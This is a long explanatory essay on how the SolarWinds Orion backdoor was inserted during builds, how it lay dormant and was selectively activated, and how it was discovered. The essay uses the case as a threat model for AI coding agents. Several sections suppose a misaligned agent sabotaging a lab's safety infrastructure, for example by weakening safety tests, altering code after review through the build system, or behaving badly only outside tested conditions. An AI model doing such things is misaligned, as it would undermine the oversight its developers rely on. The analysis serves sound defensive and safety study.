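# The SolarWinds compromise as a model for AI sabotage through trusted code

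## What was the SolarWinds compromise, and why compare an AI system with it?

In 2019 and 2020 intruders hid a backdoor in Orion, software that companies and government agencies use to monitor and manage their computer networks. A backdoor is a hidden way into a system, or a hidden behaviour in a program, that its owner does not know about. SolarWinds, the Texas company that makes Orion, unknowingly sent the backdoor to its customers in ordinary updates that carried the company's digital signature. Security specialists call this a supply-chain attack because it reaches its victims through a supplier's product or service that they already trust. The public learned of the attack on 13 December 2020, when the US security company FireEye published *Highly Evasive Attacker Leverages SolarWinds Supply Chain to Compromise Multiple Global Victims*, which described the altered updates and named the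 backdoor SUNBURST.

Orion was a good place to hide malicious code because it reaches a large part of the network it serves. It needs that reach to show technical staff the network's traffic and devices and to help them find and fix faults. According to the *Complaint* (2023) that the SEC, the US markets regulator, filed against SolarWinds, the company had more than 300,000 customers, including 499 of the Fortune 500, and Orion brought in 45% of its 2020 revenue. Federal agencies also used Orion widely, according to *Cybersecurity* (2022), a review by GAO, the US Congress's audit office. Up to 18,000 customers downloaded an infected version, though SolarWinds estimates that the intruders went on to hack fewer than 100 of them.

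The name "SolarWinds compromise" is a little misleading, because the intruders also got into organisations by means other than SolarWinds' Orion updates. In *Findings From Our Ongoing Investigations*, a post from early 2021, SolarWinds repeated a remark by the acting head of CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, that nobody should think of the campaign as "the SolarWinds campaign". SolarWinds had an obvious interest in repeating it, but the US government later also described a campaign wider than Orion. The Orion updates are the part of the campaign relevant to trusted code.

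### From source code to the customer's machine

Suppose a SolarWinds programmer wants to correct the way Orion reports a failed router. The programmer edits the source code, the text of the program, and submits the change to the repository, the shared store that holds the official copy. Before the change is added, it goes through code review, in which people or AI check what it does and whether it belongs there.

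Next, the build system, a set of machines and programs, turns the source code into the finished software that customers install. This software is mostly computer instructions, which people can read only slowly and with special tools. SolarWinds then applies code signing, which adds a cryptographic mark showing who released the file and that it has not changed since it was signed. The company posts the signed update on its website, a customer's administrator downloads and installs it, and Orion runs the new code with whatever access the customer had already given Orion.

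The intruders used a program now known as SUNSPOT to insert the backdoor into Orion while the software was being built. SolarWinds reported in May 2021 that the tampering took place in its automated build environment and that the intruders had not modified its source code repository. Some early news reports loosely describe the compromise as an attack on Orion's source code.

The tampering happened after code review but before signing, so neither check caught it. Reviewers could have read every line in the repository without finding the backdoor, and SolarWinds put a genuine signature on a file that already contained SUNBURST. The signature correctly showed that the file came from SolarWinds and had not been altered since signing, but it could not show whether the file matched the code in the repository.

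### Who the attacker was

In December 2020, FireEye tracked the intruders as UNC2452 and did not name a country. "UNC" is the label for an "uncategorized" cluster of activity that analysts are still investigating. Other firms used their own names, and MITRE's *SolarWinds Compromise*, an entry in a public catalogue of attacks, lists NOBELIUM, Dark Halo, SolarStorm and StellarParticle among them.

On 15 April 2021, the United States formally named Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service, the SVR, as the perpetrator. The White House's *Fact Sheet Imposing Costs for Harmful Foreign Activities by the Russian Government* (2021) states that US intelligence agencies had "high confidence" in that assessment, but it does not set out the evidence. The announcement was part of a wider package of sanctions and expulsions, and the British government made the same attribution that month. SolarWinds had said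 in January that its own investigation had not independently verified who was responsible.

Some support has since come from outside government. Mandiant, the intrusion-response firm that was part of FireEye in 2020, concluded in 2022 that UNC2452 was APT29, a group it had long tracked. Najafi's *Assembling the Russian Stacking Doll* gives the firm's assessment that APT29 is a Russia-based espionage group, probably sponsored by the SVR. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Updated Cyber Threat Actor Naming System* (2026) renamed APT29 ICE RELIC.

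An advanced persistent threat (APT) is a skilled, well-funded attacker, usually working for a state, that chooses its targets and stays hidden in their networks for months or years. CISA called the SolarWinds intruders an APT and noted that they were patient, careful to avoid exposure and hard to remove.

### When it happened

SolarWinds changed its account of when the intrusion began, and many older articles still carry the first version. In *New Findings From Our Investigation of SUNBURST*, posted on 11 January 2021, SolarWinds traced the earliest suspicious activity to September 2019. Krebs on Security (2021), a security news site, gave the day as 4 September. In its next account, the company said it had not yet determined when the intruders first got in. In a later update, which TechTarget dates to 7 May 2021, it reported evidence that they had been in its systems for at least nine months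 before a test run in October 2019.

*Hackers targeted SolarWinds earlier than previously known* (Tucker, 2021), an Associated Press report, said that the company's chief executive, Sudhakar Ramakrishna, had told a conference in May 2021 of "very early recon activities" in January 2019, nine months before October 2019. GAO still used September 2019 in an article that spring but adopted January 2019 in its 2022 review. January 2019 is best read as the earliest access that investigators have confirmed. The SEC allowed that the intruders might have got in before then by some other means.

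| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| January 2019 | Earliest known access to SolarWinds' systems | GAO, citing SolarWinds' chief executive |
| October 2019 | Intruders test whether they can insert code into an Orion release | SolarWinds |
| 20 February 2020 | SUNSPOT begins to insert SUNBURST into Orion releases | SolarWinds |
| 24 March 2020 | SolarWinds signs the infected file that FireEye later analysed | FireEye |
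| March to June 2020 | SolarWinds releases infected versions of Orion | SolarWinds |
| June 2020 | Intruders remove SUNBURST from SolarWinds' environment | SolarWinds |
| 12 December 2020 | FireEye tells SolarWinds about the backdoor | SolarWinds |
| 13 December 2020 | FireEye publishes its findings | FireEye |
| 15 April 2021 | United States names the SVR | White House |

SolarWinds dated the test run to October 2019, but the SEC placed it in November. October is the safer choice, since SolarWinds tied the test to a particular Orion release of that month. The SEC's complaint also needs some care as a source, because its allegations never went to trial. The SEC dropped the case in November 2025, according to its *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025). The dismissal was "with prejudice", which means that the SEC cannot bring the same claims again.

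Based on these dates, the intruders had access for almost two years before anyone outside SolarWinds told the company about the backdoor. They spent at least nine months looking around before they tested anything, and about four more months passed between the test and the insertion of the real backdoor. When FireEye published its findings, the intruders had been gone from the build for about six months, but copies of the backdoor were still running on customers' machines.

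### The comparison with a coding agent

AI laboratories now use coding agents, which are AI systems that read, write, run and submit code with little step-by-step human direction. Laboratories trust these agents to write code that other people and programs will run, so any harmful code an agent wrote could reach them by the same route as its useful code. An engineer who fetches the latest version of a shared codebase has no particular reason to read every new line, just as an Orion customer had no particular reason to examine the contents of an update with a valid SolarWinds signature.

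The worry is greatest for safety infrastructure, the code a laboratory uses to test, monitor, restrict and secure its AI models. Because this is software like any other, a laboratory may well have coding agents maintain it, including the parts that monitor coding agents. Orion's customers were in a similar position, since attackers entered their networks through the software they had bought to monitor those networks.

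Sabotage here means deliberate tampering by an AI system with the systems or decisions of the organisation it works in. Intent is hard to establish, because an agent that leaves out a security check by mistake may submit exactly the same code as one that leaves it out on purpose. Intent was easier to establish for SUNBURST once analysts had the code, because it was written to disguise its traffic as Orion's own and to look for security tools before it acted.

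The usual explanation for why an AI system might commit sabotage is misalignment, meaning aims or behaviour that conflict with what its developers intended. A misaligned model might never sabotage anything if it lacks the opportunity or ability. Its harmful aims or behaviour can also appear only in certain circumstances, so tests carried out in other circumstances may miss them.

Engineers decide which of these possibilities to defend against by writing a threat model, which describes what they want to protect, who might attack it, what that attacker can do and which routes are open. Customers who installed signed Orion updates without further checks assumed that the supplier's build system was safe. A laboratory that plans only for outside hackers and disloyal employees similarly assumes that its coding agents are safe. The comparison with SolarWinds is an argument for counting those agents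 as possible attackers, but it is not evidence that any agent intends to attack.

How much others can learn from SolarWinds depends partly on whether its weakness was unusual. In January 2021 the company said that its way of building software was common throughout the industry and that the same thing might be happening elsewhere, though it had an interest in saying so. The SEC alleged in its complaint that the intruders got in through a weakness in remote access that a SolarWinds engineer had pointed out months earlier. SolarWinds said it did not know precisely how they first got in. The SEC and the company may both be right, since the SEC's allegation concerns how the intruders entered, while the company's claim about building software concerns what they could do once inside. Only the company's claim carries over to a coding agent, because the laboratory has already given the agent access.

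The SolarWinds compromise differs from potential AI sabotage in its purpose and point of entry. The SVR's known purpose was to collect information, although the White House noted that its access could also have been used to disrupt systems. The concern about AI sabotage extends to damage, such as changing a safety test so that it no longer detects what it should. The SolarWinds intruders needed stolen employee credentials and months of preparation to reach a stage of the process that no reviewer saw. A coding agent gets access as part of its job, but it normally submits its changes at the start of the process, where a reviewer can read them. That protection weakens if the laboratory also lets the agent change the build system, because the agent could then alter software after it is reviewed and before it is signed, as the intruders did.

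## How did malicious code get into a signed update?

The intruders had to learn how SolarWinds built Orion before they could tamper with the build. During their long stay in the company's systems, they moved files that SolarWinds believes held source code for Orion and other products, though it could not recover the contents. The main public source on how the tampering worked is *SUNSPOT*, a January 2021 analysis by CrowdStrike, a security company that helped SolarWinds investigate. According to the analysis, the intruders understood the steps and tools that produced Orion before they wrote the SUNSPOT malware.

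### The test run

The intruders began with a harmless change to the code. Adam Meyers, who led CrowdStrike's work on the case, traced it to 12 September 2019 in an interview for *A ‘worst nightmare’ cyberattack*, an April 2021 investigation by the US public radio network NPR. The added code only checked which of two common types of processor the computer had and returned a zero or a one. SolarWinds shipped this test code to customers in its October 2019 release of Orion, as Krebs on Security reported.

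Inserting such unremarkable code let the intruders test their plan with little risk. An engineer who found it would probably have taken it for a leftover from an earlier project. Once it appeared in a published release, the intruders knew that they could insert code during the build and that SolarWinds would sign and distribute it. They could not yet know whether a full backdoor would also go unnoticed, since a backdoor is much larger and has more ways to go wrong.

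The SEC's *Amended Complaint* (2024) alleges that the hackers kept entering the company's network throughout the next five months. It also alleges that from about December 2019 they copied some seven million emails from more than 70 employees, including security staff. NPR's statement that the hackers "disappeared for five months" can therefore only be true of the build.

### What SUNSPOT did during a build

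CrowdStrike examined a copy of SUNSPOT with an internal date of 20 February 2020. Programmers can falsify such dates, but this one matches the day SolarWinds says the attackers began inserting SUNBURST. SolarWinds described the tool as an "updated version", which suggests that an earlier version had made the test changes.

SUNSPOT did its work around the compiler, the program that translates source code into instructions a computer can run. The sequence was as follows:

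1. SUNSPOT ran in the background on the build server and checked continually whether a build had started.
2. When one had, it checked whether the product was Orion and left the build alone if it was not.
3. If the product was Orion, SUNSPOT saved a copy of one source file and put another version in its place. The new version kept the file's normal functions but also contained SUNBURST.
4. The compiler translated the altered file along with the rest of Orion.
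5. When the build ended, SUNSPOT restored the original file and deleted the spare copy.

The timing mattered because software companies often audit their code just before a build. Meyers told NPR that the intruders knew this and made the swap at the last possible moment, after any audit would have ended. The altered file stayed on the server only while the build ran. An engineer who opened it before or after the build would have seen SolarWinds' original code.

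Little of this method was specific to Orion. Meyers said the intruders could have reconfigured the code for any number of other products. CrowdStrike found that SUNSPOT could replace several files at once, although the copy it examined replaced only one. SolarWinds found no trace of SUNBURST in any of its other products, which number more than 70.

### Why the intruders took care not to break the build

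CrowdStrike concluded that build errors would very likely have led SolarWinds developers to investigate and discover the intruders. Such an error could have occurred if a programmer had added a function to the file that SUNSPOT replaced, and other parts of Orion had started to use it. The intruders' version of the file, prepared earlier, would have lacked that function, so the compiler would have stopped with an error. Engineers would have wanted to know why the code worked on the programmer's own machine but failed on the build server. They might have opened the file on the server and found a large block of code that nobody recognised.

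SUNSPOT replaced the file on the server only if it matched the version the intruders expected. It also checked that its replacement was intact. The intruders made sure that their additions produced no compiler warnings about doubtful code, which can appear even when a build succeeds. They also gave themselves a way to shut SUNSPOT down safely between builds, because stopping it mid-swap could have left the altered file behind.

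This caution meant that whenever a SolarWinds programmer edited the chosen file, SUNSPOT would stop infecting Orion until the intruders prepared a new replacement. The intruders could miss some builds and still succeed, since a single infected release could reach thousands of customers. The SEC counted only three infected builds.

The intruders took similar care to hide who they were. When Meyers and his colleagues decrypted the code, they hoped to find comments in Russian or Chinese, or at least some revealing names. According to NPR, the intruders had removed every such trace.

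### Why the ordinary checks passed

The intruders altered only a working copy of one file on the build server and did not change SolarWinds' repository. SUNSPOT restored that copy after the build, so an engineer who then compared the server's files with the repository would have found no difference.

The build didn't catch the malicious code either. A successful build shows that the code compiles and its parts fit together, which is also true of competently written malicious code. Ordinary product tests can miss such code too, because they mostly check whether software does what its designers want. Orion still monitored networks as it should, and SUNBURST lay dormant at first.

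The last check was the signature. A publisher signs its software using a pair of matching keys, which are very large numbers. It keeps the private key secret and makes the public key available to everyone. The publisher's software first calculates a hash of the file, a short string of characters that will almost certainly change if even one character of the file does. It then uses the private key to turn the hash into a signature. When the file arrives, the customer's computer calculates the hash again and uses the public key to check that the signature matches that hash.

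A valid signature is good evidence that someone with access to the publisher's private key signed the file and that nobody has changed it since. Both were true of the infected file, which FireEye identified as a signed component of Orion.

A signature cannot show which source code a file came from, what the file will do when it runs, or whether anyone at the company has looked at it. The hash covers whatever file the build system delivers, so signing works the same way for a clean file and an infected one.

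The intruders changed the software before SolarWinds signed it, so the company signed the backdoor along with the rest of the update. If they had altered the update after signing, for example on the company's download site, its hash would have changed and the signature would no longer have matched. To sign the altered version, they would have had to steal the private key or find some other way to use it. Many companies keep their signing keys in tamper-resistant hardware to prevent theft, but this would not have helped here.

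Meyers compared the method to slipping a razor blade into a sweet just before a machine seals the wrapper. The comparison fits because the seal is real and unbroken and gives the buyer a reason not to look inside.

Each of these checks worked as intended, but none of them compared the finished program with the source code in the repository. That comparison is hard because compiled software looks nothing like its source, and two builds of the same source can differ for harmless reasons, such as the time recorded in the file. Reproducible builds, which remove such differences, are one of the defences that drew more attention after the attack.

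### Thompson's warning about trusted tools

Programmers had known for decades that clean source code does not guarantee a clean program. *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984) makes the classic argument that reading a program's source code cannot show that the program is safe if the tools that build it are untrustworthy. Ken Thompson, co-creator of the Unix operating system, first presented it in 1983 as his lecture for the Turing Award, the most prestigious prize in computing.

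Thompson built the argument in three steps. He began with the old programming puzzle of writing a program that prints its own complete source code. Such programs exist, and they can carry any amount of extra material, which they reproduce along with their own code.

Programmers often write a compiler in the language it translates, so they need the existing compiler to build each new version. Suppose they want the compiler to recognise a new symbol for the vertical tab, a control character with the numerical code 11. The existing compiler does not recognise the symbol, so they write the number 11 into the source code, build a new compiler and install it. They can then replace the number with the symbol in the source code, because the installed compiler translates the symbol to 11. Every later version of the compiler will still contain the number, even though it no longer appears in the source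 code.

Thompson then used the same trick to hide a backdoor. He altered a compiler so that whenever it compiled the Unix login program, it added a second password that he knew. Anyone who read the compiler's source code would have noticed this, so he made a second change, which had the compiler insert both changes whenever it compiled a new version of itself. He could then delete them from the source code. The source code of the login program and the compiler was now clean, but anyone who built either one with the installed compiler got a tampered version.

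Ken Thompson concluded, "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." He added that no amount of checking source code would protect people from untrusted code. He had used a compiler as his example, but said that other programs that handle programs would have worked as well, and that tampering becomes harder to detect the closer it gets to the hardware.

Thompson actually built the backdoor. Russ Cox, a programmer who worked on the Go language, obtained the original code from him and ran it on a simulated Unix system, as described in *Running the "Reflections on Trusting Trust" Compiler* (Cox, 2023). Cox dated the code to June 1975 at the latest and was surprised that it was only 99 lines plus a 20-line script. Thompson had arranged for another group at Bell Labs, where he worked, to copy the altered compiler. The group noticed that something was wrong because a bug made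 the compiler grow slightly each time it compiled itself. They eventually got a clean compiler, though Thompson recalled in 2023 that they never found out what the problem had been. SUNSPOT's makers tried hard to avoid side effects like the compiler's growth.

SUNSPOT supports Thompson's point about source code, since no review of SolarWinds' repository could have revealed the backdoor. The case even suggests that his conclusion, that you can't trust code you did not totally create yourself, is too reassuring if people apply it only to their own product's code. SolarWinds' programmers had written the original version of the file that the intruders replaced, but this did not protect them because the intruders controlled the machine that compiled it.

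The case does not support his more alarming claim, that a backdoor can persist inside the compiler with no trace in any source code. SolarWinds' compiler correctly translated the file it received. The malicious code existed as source code on the build server, though only during a build, so a full record of what the compiler read would have exposed it. SUNSPOT was also a separate program that investigators could find and analyze.

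SUNSPOT had to be present each time it infected a build, so SolarWinds could have produced a clean copy of Orion by compiling the same repository with the same compiler on an uninfected machine. This approach would have failed with Thompson's compiler, because the backdoor would have moved to the new machine with the compiler. Defenders would have needed a different compiler they had reason to trust.

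SUNSPOT therefore supports a more modest claim than Thompson's, that the source code people review may not be the source code the compiler reads. That is still worrying, because the attack took far less ingenuity than a backdoor in the compiler. Cox wrote that nobody needs Thompson's backdoor, since there are much easier ways to attack a software supply chain. He also observed that people run so much unchecked code that you would expect many more disasters than have happened, and he concluded that computer security must be better than it seems. But customers had the SolarWinds backdoor for months before anyone identified it, so a lack of known disasters is only weak evidence of good security.

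### How the intruders first got in

The public record is much clearer about the build than about the original break-in. In early 2021, SolarWinds thought the attackers had most likely used stolen login details, a then-unknown flaw in another company's application, or both. By May, its three main candidates were a previously unknown flaw in an outside product, password guessing, and targeted deception of employees, such as a phishing email, though it had not ruled out others. It did rule out the attackers having used a known flaw that SolarWinds had failed to patch.

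The SEC alleged that in January 2019 the intruders used stolen login details to enter SolarWinds' virtual private network (VPN), which employees use to connect from outside the office. They allegedly connected from a device that the company did not manage. The company's engineer had pointed out this weakness in June 2018 and again in a presentation to managers that August. In January 2020, one of those managers noted that the engineer's recommendation "did not get any traction".

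The SEC's account and the company's list are compatible. The SEC described where the intruders entered but not how they obtained the login details, which could have come from phishing or password guessing. CISA found that intruders in the wider campaign had abused legitimate accounts to enter other organisations, which makes that route plausible here but does not confirm it.

Little evidence supports the popular explanation that the password "solarwinds123" led to the attack. A security researcher, Vinoth Kumar, had found the password on a public message board. SolarWinds told NPR that it belonged to a file-transfer site and had nothing to do with the break-in. The company's chief executive conceded that such a weak password was still a problem, because people might have downloaded something from the site believing it came from SolarWinds.

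It is also not fully clear how the intruders got from the break-in to the build server. The SEC alleged that they used several administrator accounts to move from the corporate network into the software development network, and disabled antivirus software along the way. CrowdStrike's account starts with SUNSPOT already on the build server and does not explain how the intruders put it there.

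## How did the backdoor wait, and how were its real targets chosen?

SolarWinds' infected updates gave the intruders a possible way into thousands of networks, but they ignored nearly all of them. From the many infected organisations, they chose a few to break into by hand, a practice called follow-on targeting. The time spent choosing added to earlier delays. The intruders had already spent months preparing the first infected release, and the backdoor then lay dormant on each customer's machine for up to two weeks.

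### Preparation, dormancy and the wait for an operator

About 14 months passed between the earliest known access to SolarWinds and the first infected release in March 2020. The company's chief executive, Ramakrishna (2021), told the US Senate's intelligence committee that the intruders spent part of that time exploring its networks.

Before releasing anything, the intruders also had to set up somewhere for customers' infected machines to report to. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that the intruders acquired most of the campaign's internet infrastructure between December 2019 and March 2020.

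After a customer installed the update, SUNBURST stayed inactive for up to two weeks, according to FireEye. Microsoft's analysis gave two weeks as the minimum. FireEye's *SUNBURST Additional Technical Details* (2021), a closer study of the code, puts the delay at just under two weeks. The intruders had written the delay into the program, so no operator had to act during it.

Administrators tend to watch a new update most closely in its first few days. By the time SUNBURST first contacted the intruders, an administrator had little reason to connect odd traffic with an update from earlier in the month. A customer that tested the update for a week would have seen only Orion's normal behaviour. Tests of AI models can similarly miss behaviour that appears only in circumstances the tests don't reproduce. FireEye believes that the delay and SUNBURST's checks of its surroundings helped it evade antivirus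 software and investigators for seven months.

After the dormant period, the backdoor waited for a human operator, and it went on waiting in organisations that the intruders never chose. Customers began to receive it in late March 2020, so the earliest copies would have become active around mid-April. Microsoft allowed about another month for the intruders to select victims and prepare tools for them, and estimated from these dates that hands-on work most likely began in May. This fits what Microsoft saw on a handful of machines, where further activity closely followed the backdoor's first contact in May and June.

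### How the intruders learned where the backdoor was

When the dormant period ended, SUNBURST sent a short message to a server that FireEye calls the coordinator. The message contained the encoded name of the infected machine's internal network. Organisations often name their networks after themselves, so the name could be enough for the intruders to identify the machine's owner.

The coordinator's replies controlled which of three modes SUNBURST ran in:

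- **Passive:** SUNBURST checked in from time to time and otherwise did nothing. Every copy started in this mode.
- **Active:** SUNBURST contacted another server, from which operators could send detailed commands, such as to transfer a file or run a program.
- **Disabled:** SUNBURST stopped permanently.

Operators could also return an active copy to passive mode and activate it again later.

If a furniture retailer and a foreign ministry both installed the same update, the intruders could leave the retailer's copy passive, or disable it, and activate the ministry's. An analyst who compared the two installed files would have found them identical, because only the instructions sent afterwards differed.

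The intruders may have had a customer list to help them choose targets. SolarWinds' *An Investigative Update of the Cyberattack*, from May 2021, reports that they moved a file that may have held data from the company's customer portal, which included customers' names and details that identified their registered Orion servers. SolarWinds could not recover the file's contents, so this evidence does not show whether the intruders used such a list.

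FireEye established how the modes worked by taking the program apart, but it inferred why the intruders disabled some copies. They may have had no interest in the victim, or they may have finished their work there. FireEye therefore warned investigators that a disabled copy did not prove the intruders had left a network alone.

On most of the infected machines that Microsoft examined, SUNBURST contacted the coordinator and no significant activity followed.

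### How many organisations the intruders broke into

About 33,000 SolarWinds customers used Orion, according to a company filing that KrebsOnSecurity (2020) reported. Up to 18,000 of them downloaded an infected version, and many news stories counted them all as victims.

The best-known count of actual break-ins comes from the White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Jen Psaki and Deputy National Security Advisor* (2021), the transcript of a briefing on 17 February. Anne Neuberger, the deputy national security adviser responsible for cybersecurity, said that the intruders had compromised nine federal agencies and about 100 companies. Those organisations account for about 0.6% of the 18,000 downloads.

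SolarWinds used a different method to reach its own estimate that the intruders had hacked fewer than 100 customers. It first excluded customers that had downloaded the file but never installed it, and those that had installed it on servers without internet access, where SUNBURST could not contact the intruders. It then used a sample of DNS data, the records that computers leave when they look up an internet address, and found that only a very small proportion of the remaining customers had any activity with the intruders' command server. The company presumably means the server that took over from the coordinator, because most of the infected machines Microsoft examined had contacted the coordinator itself.

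The two estimates differ partly because they count different things. SolarWinds counted only customers hacked through SUNBURST. Neuberger did not say how the intruders had entered each of her 109 organisations, and the wider campaign also used other routes. Her figure was a running total of known cases, with the number of companies rounded, whereas SolarWinds extrapolated from a sample. SolarWinds had an interest in a low figure, but the two estimates are so close that choosing between them makes little difference.

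The 0.6% share is less certain than either count, because the intruders could only break in through copies of the update that customers ran on connected servers. SolarWinds did not say how many customers never installed the update or kept their servers offline. If only half of the 18,000 ran it on a connected server, the intruders broke into about 1.2% of the networks they could reach.

Neuberger warned that investigators might find more victims, but the count of agencies, at least, changed little. In a January statement quoted by TechTarget, US agencies put the number at "fewer than ten." In March, officials still referred to nine, according to the White House's *Background Press Call by Senior Administration Officials on the Administration's Response* (2021).

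Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, gave an earlier and narrower count in a post, *A moment of reckoning* (2020). He wrote that the company had identified more than 40 customers that the attackers "targeted more precisely" and compromised by further means. About 80% were in the United States, and the rest were in Canada, Mexico, Belgium, Spain, the United Kingdom, Israel and the United Arab Emirates. About 44% were in the information technology sector, according to CRN's *SolarWinds Hack Compromised 40-plus Microsoft Customers*. These shares cover only the Microsoft customers identified in the first days of the investigation, though Neuberger also said that many of the compromised companies were technology firms.

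| Group | Number | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Orion customers | About 33,000 | KrebsOnSecurity, citing SolarWinds |
| Customers that downloaded an infected version | Up to 18,000 | SolarWinds |
| Organisations known to be compromised by February 2021 | 9 agencies and about 100 companies | White House |
| Customers hacked through SUNBURST | Fewer than 100 | SolarWinds |
| Microsoft customers attacked further, as of 17 December 2020 | More than 40 | Microsoft |

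### Why the intruders broke into so few

Infecting one more customer took the intruders almost no effort, because SolarWinds distributed the backdoor for them, but breaking in by hand took a lot of work. Microsoft found that they prepared a different version of their later tools for each machine and avoided reusing names, settings or internet addresses. It called this an "incredible effort" that other attackers do not normally make. The intruders did this so that a clue from one victim would be of little use to investigators at another. Repeating that work for thousands of organisations would have been hard, so they had good reason to reserve it for the targets with the most valuable intelligence.

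The attackers also had to consider the risk of discovery. Every customer had received the same backdoor, so a single alert security team could expose the whole campaign. If each hands-on intrusion had an independent 1% chance of exposing it, the chance of getting through 109 intrusions unnoticed would be 0.99 to the power of 109, or about 33%. For 18,000 intrusions it would be practically zero. The 1% is invented and real risks would vary from victim to victim, but the calculation shows how quickly small risks add up. Passive copies of the backdoor carried some risk too, though a program that only checks in now and then gives defenders much less to notice than an operator exploring the network.

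The intruders tried to protect the SUNBURST backdoor even in the networks they entered. Microsoft found that they kept their later tools as separate as possible from Orion. It concluded that they considered the backdoor too valuable to lose and hoped that a defender who found a later tool would not trace it back to the Orion update.

Alan Paller, research director of the SANS Institute, a security training company, told KrebsOnSecurity that the intruders had probably ranked organisations by the value of what they could take, scored each one on the skill of its "malware hunters", and started with valuable targets that scored low. Paller was speculating within days of the discovery, and these accounts include no document that supports him.

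FireEye is an interesting test of his idea because finding intruders was the company's business. If the intruders did keep such a ranking, they either left FireEye until late or decided it was worth the risk. FireEye declined to tell KrebsOnSecurity when the intruders started taking its files, so the public evidence does not settle the matter.

SolarWinds established that the intruders removed SUNBURST from its build environment in June 2020, but did not find out why. Microsoft suggested that they might by then have reached enough interesting targets and turned to the networks they had chosen. They may equally have wanted to leave less evidence at SolarWinds.

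### What happened inside the chosen networks

In the cases Microsoft studied, the intruders used SUNBURST to bring in a customised version of Cobalt Strike, a commercial product that security testers use to imitate attackers. They placed these tools between 8 am and 5 pm UTC, which suggests people working a day shift. They then moved to other machines on the network.

FireEye found that the attackers preferred to use genuine login details and ordinary remote access, and that they routinely removed their backdoors once they had such access. They then no longer needed Orion, so a victim could uninstall the infected update and still have intruders in its network, signed in as its own staff.

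Neuberger said that the intruders had concentrated on "the identity part of the network", which is the hardest part to clean up. Identity systems check who a user is and then let that user into email, shared files and cloud services, which run on a supplier's computers. An intruder who controls these systems can open an employee's mailbox by signing in as that employee, and the supplier's records may show only a normal visit. Based on the intruders' techniques, Neuberger thought they had probably compromised any files or emails on an affected network, but she did not claim that investigators had found proof for every file.

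The intruders read email at the US Treasury and Commerce departments, according to news reports that KrebsOnSecurity summarised. They also stole about 300 of FireEye's own software tools, which the company used to help clients secure their systems. FireEye confirmed to KrebsOnSecurity that the theft resulted from the SolarWinds compromise.

Microsoft investigated the compromise and was also a victim of it. On 17 December 2020 it said it had found and removed infected Orion files from its own network, and had no evidence of access to customer data or to the systems that run its services. Two weeks later it reported that someone had used an internal account to view some of its source code, as TechTarget noted. The later report does not contradict the first statement, but it shows how much an early account of a break-in can leave out.

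In October 2024, the SEC settled cases against four technology firms over what they had told investors. All four had unknowingly installed SUNBURST, according to *SEC Charges Four Companies for Misleading Cyber Disclosures* (2024), a summary by the law firm Debevoise. Because the companies settled, the SEC never had to prove these findings at trial.

One of the four was Check Point, which sells security products. According to the law firm McDermott Will & Emery, the SEC found that the intruders had access to its network "unmonitored for several months", installed unauthorised software and tried to move to other parts of the network.

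Another was Avaya, a communications company, where SUNBURST made contact with the intruders but apparently did nothing more. Avaya still suffered a breach of its cloud email by other means. An organisation could therefore have an inactive copy of SUNBURST and still have a serious break-in, so the low number of active backdoors is not a reliable count of serious break-ins. CyberScoop's *SEC hits four companies with fines for misleading disclosures around SolarWinds hack* reports that the SEC's findings on Avaya and Unisys, a third company in the group, also describe intruders monitoring the email of security incident responders. The intruders could have learned from this email how much the responders knew about them.

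### What the intruders wanted

Investigators could establish which organisations the intruders entered and, in some cases, what they read or took, but had to infer the purpose. In a January 2021 statement, the US agencies said they believed at the time that the campaign was "an intelligence gathering effort". Neuberger said espionage was certainly one goal, because several of the nine victim agencies were of high interest to foreign intelligence services.

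That is a strong inference, and the later attribution to the SVR, an intelligence service, supports it. The list is weaker evidence of why the intruders chose so many technology companies. They may have wanted those companies' own secrets, or a way to reach the companies' customers. Neuberger pointed out that some of these firms' products could be used to launch further intrusions, but she was describing what the access made possible, not the intruders' motive.

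Officials and companies also disagreed about whether to call the campaign targeted. Neuberger described a "broad and indiscriminate effort", while SolarWinds said the small number of hacked customers was consistent with a highly targeted attack. They were describing different stages of the campaign. The intruders sent the backdoor to every customer that downloaded the update, then chose their targets carefully. Smith objected mainly to the first stage. In his view it was not "espionage as usual", because the intruders had created a serious weakness in thousands of networks, and damaged trust in software updates generally, for the benefit of one country's intelligence agency.

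The intruders also had the means to cause damage, since SUNBURST's commands let an operator delete files, stop programs and restart a machine. When a reporter asked Neuberger in February 2021 whether investigators had ruled out the deletion or manipulation of data, she said they had not ruled out "potential additional activity".

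## Why did discovery take so long?

SolarWinds' first timeline dated the break-in to September 2019, and ITPro's *SolarWinds hackers first breached systems in September 2019* gave 4 September as the probable day. FireEye published its findings 466 days later, on 13 December 2020. SolarWinds has since moved the earliest known access back to January 2019. GAO and the SEC give only the month, so the revised delay is between 682 and 712 days.

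The customers' delay was shorter, because nobody outside SolarWinds had the backdoor until the company released the first infected version of Orion.

| Starting point | Date | Days until disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest known access, as revised | January 2019 | 682 to 712 |
| Earliest access in SolarWinds' first timeline | 4 September 2019 | 466 |
| SUNSPOT begins to insert the backdoor | 20 February 2020 | 297 |
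| SolarWinds signs the infected file that FireEye later analysed | 24 March 2020 | 264 |
| US Justice Department notices odd traffic from Orion | May 2020 | 196 to 226 |

For most of the first year, only SolarWinds could have noticed anything. Unit 42 later found two copies of altered Orion software from October 2019, but these contained the harmless test code. Customers had little chance of seeing the backdoor at work before about mid-April 2020, when the earliest copies came out of dormancy. That left them about eight months to notice it.

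### How FireEye found the backdoor

FireEye discovered the campaign because the intruders had broken into its own network. Kevin Mandia, its chief executive, later told the CBS programme *60 Minutes* about the first odd sign. Employees who signed in from home had to enter a code from a registered phone, and a member of the security staff noticed that one employee had two phones registered. The security team called the employee, who had not registered the second one.

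Someone else was evidently signing in as that employee. FireEye investigated, found that the intruders had taken its software tools, and announced the theft on 8 December 2020. It also had to work out how they had got in. Mandia told the Senate intelligence committee in February 2021 that the earliest evidence of the intrusion was on the server that ran Orion. After running out of other leads, his investigators took the Orion software apart and found the backdoor inside a signed file, which he told the senators was the last place anyone would look.

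The public record does not show how long this took. FireEye declined to tell KrebsOnSecurity exactly when it had learned of its own intrusion.

The first clue came from what the intruders did inside FireEye's network rather than from SUNBURST itself. If they had left FireEye's copy of the backdoor passive, FireEye would have had no second phone on an employee's account to notice. An ordinary company that noticed the phone might have removed it, changed the employee's password and closed the case. FireEye had specialists who could take apart a supplier's compiled software and, as a security company, a strong reason to find out how it had been robbed.

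### The Justice Department's trial of Orion

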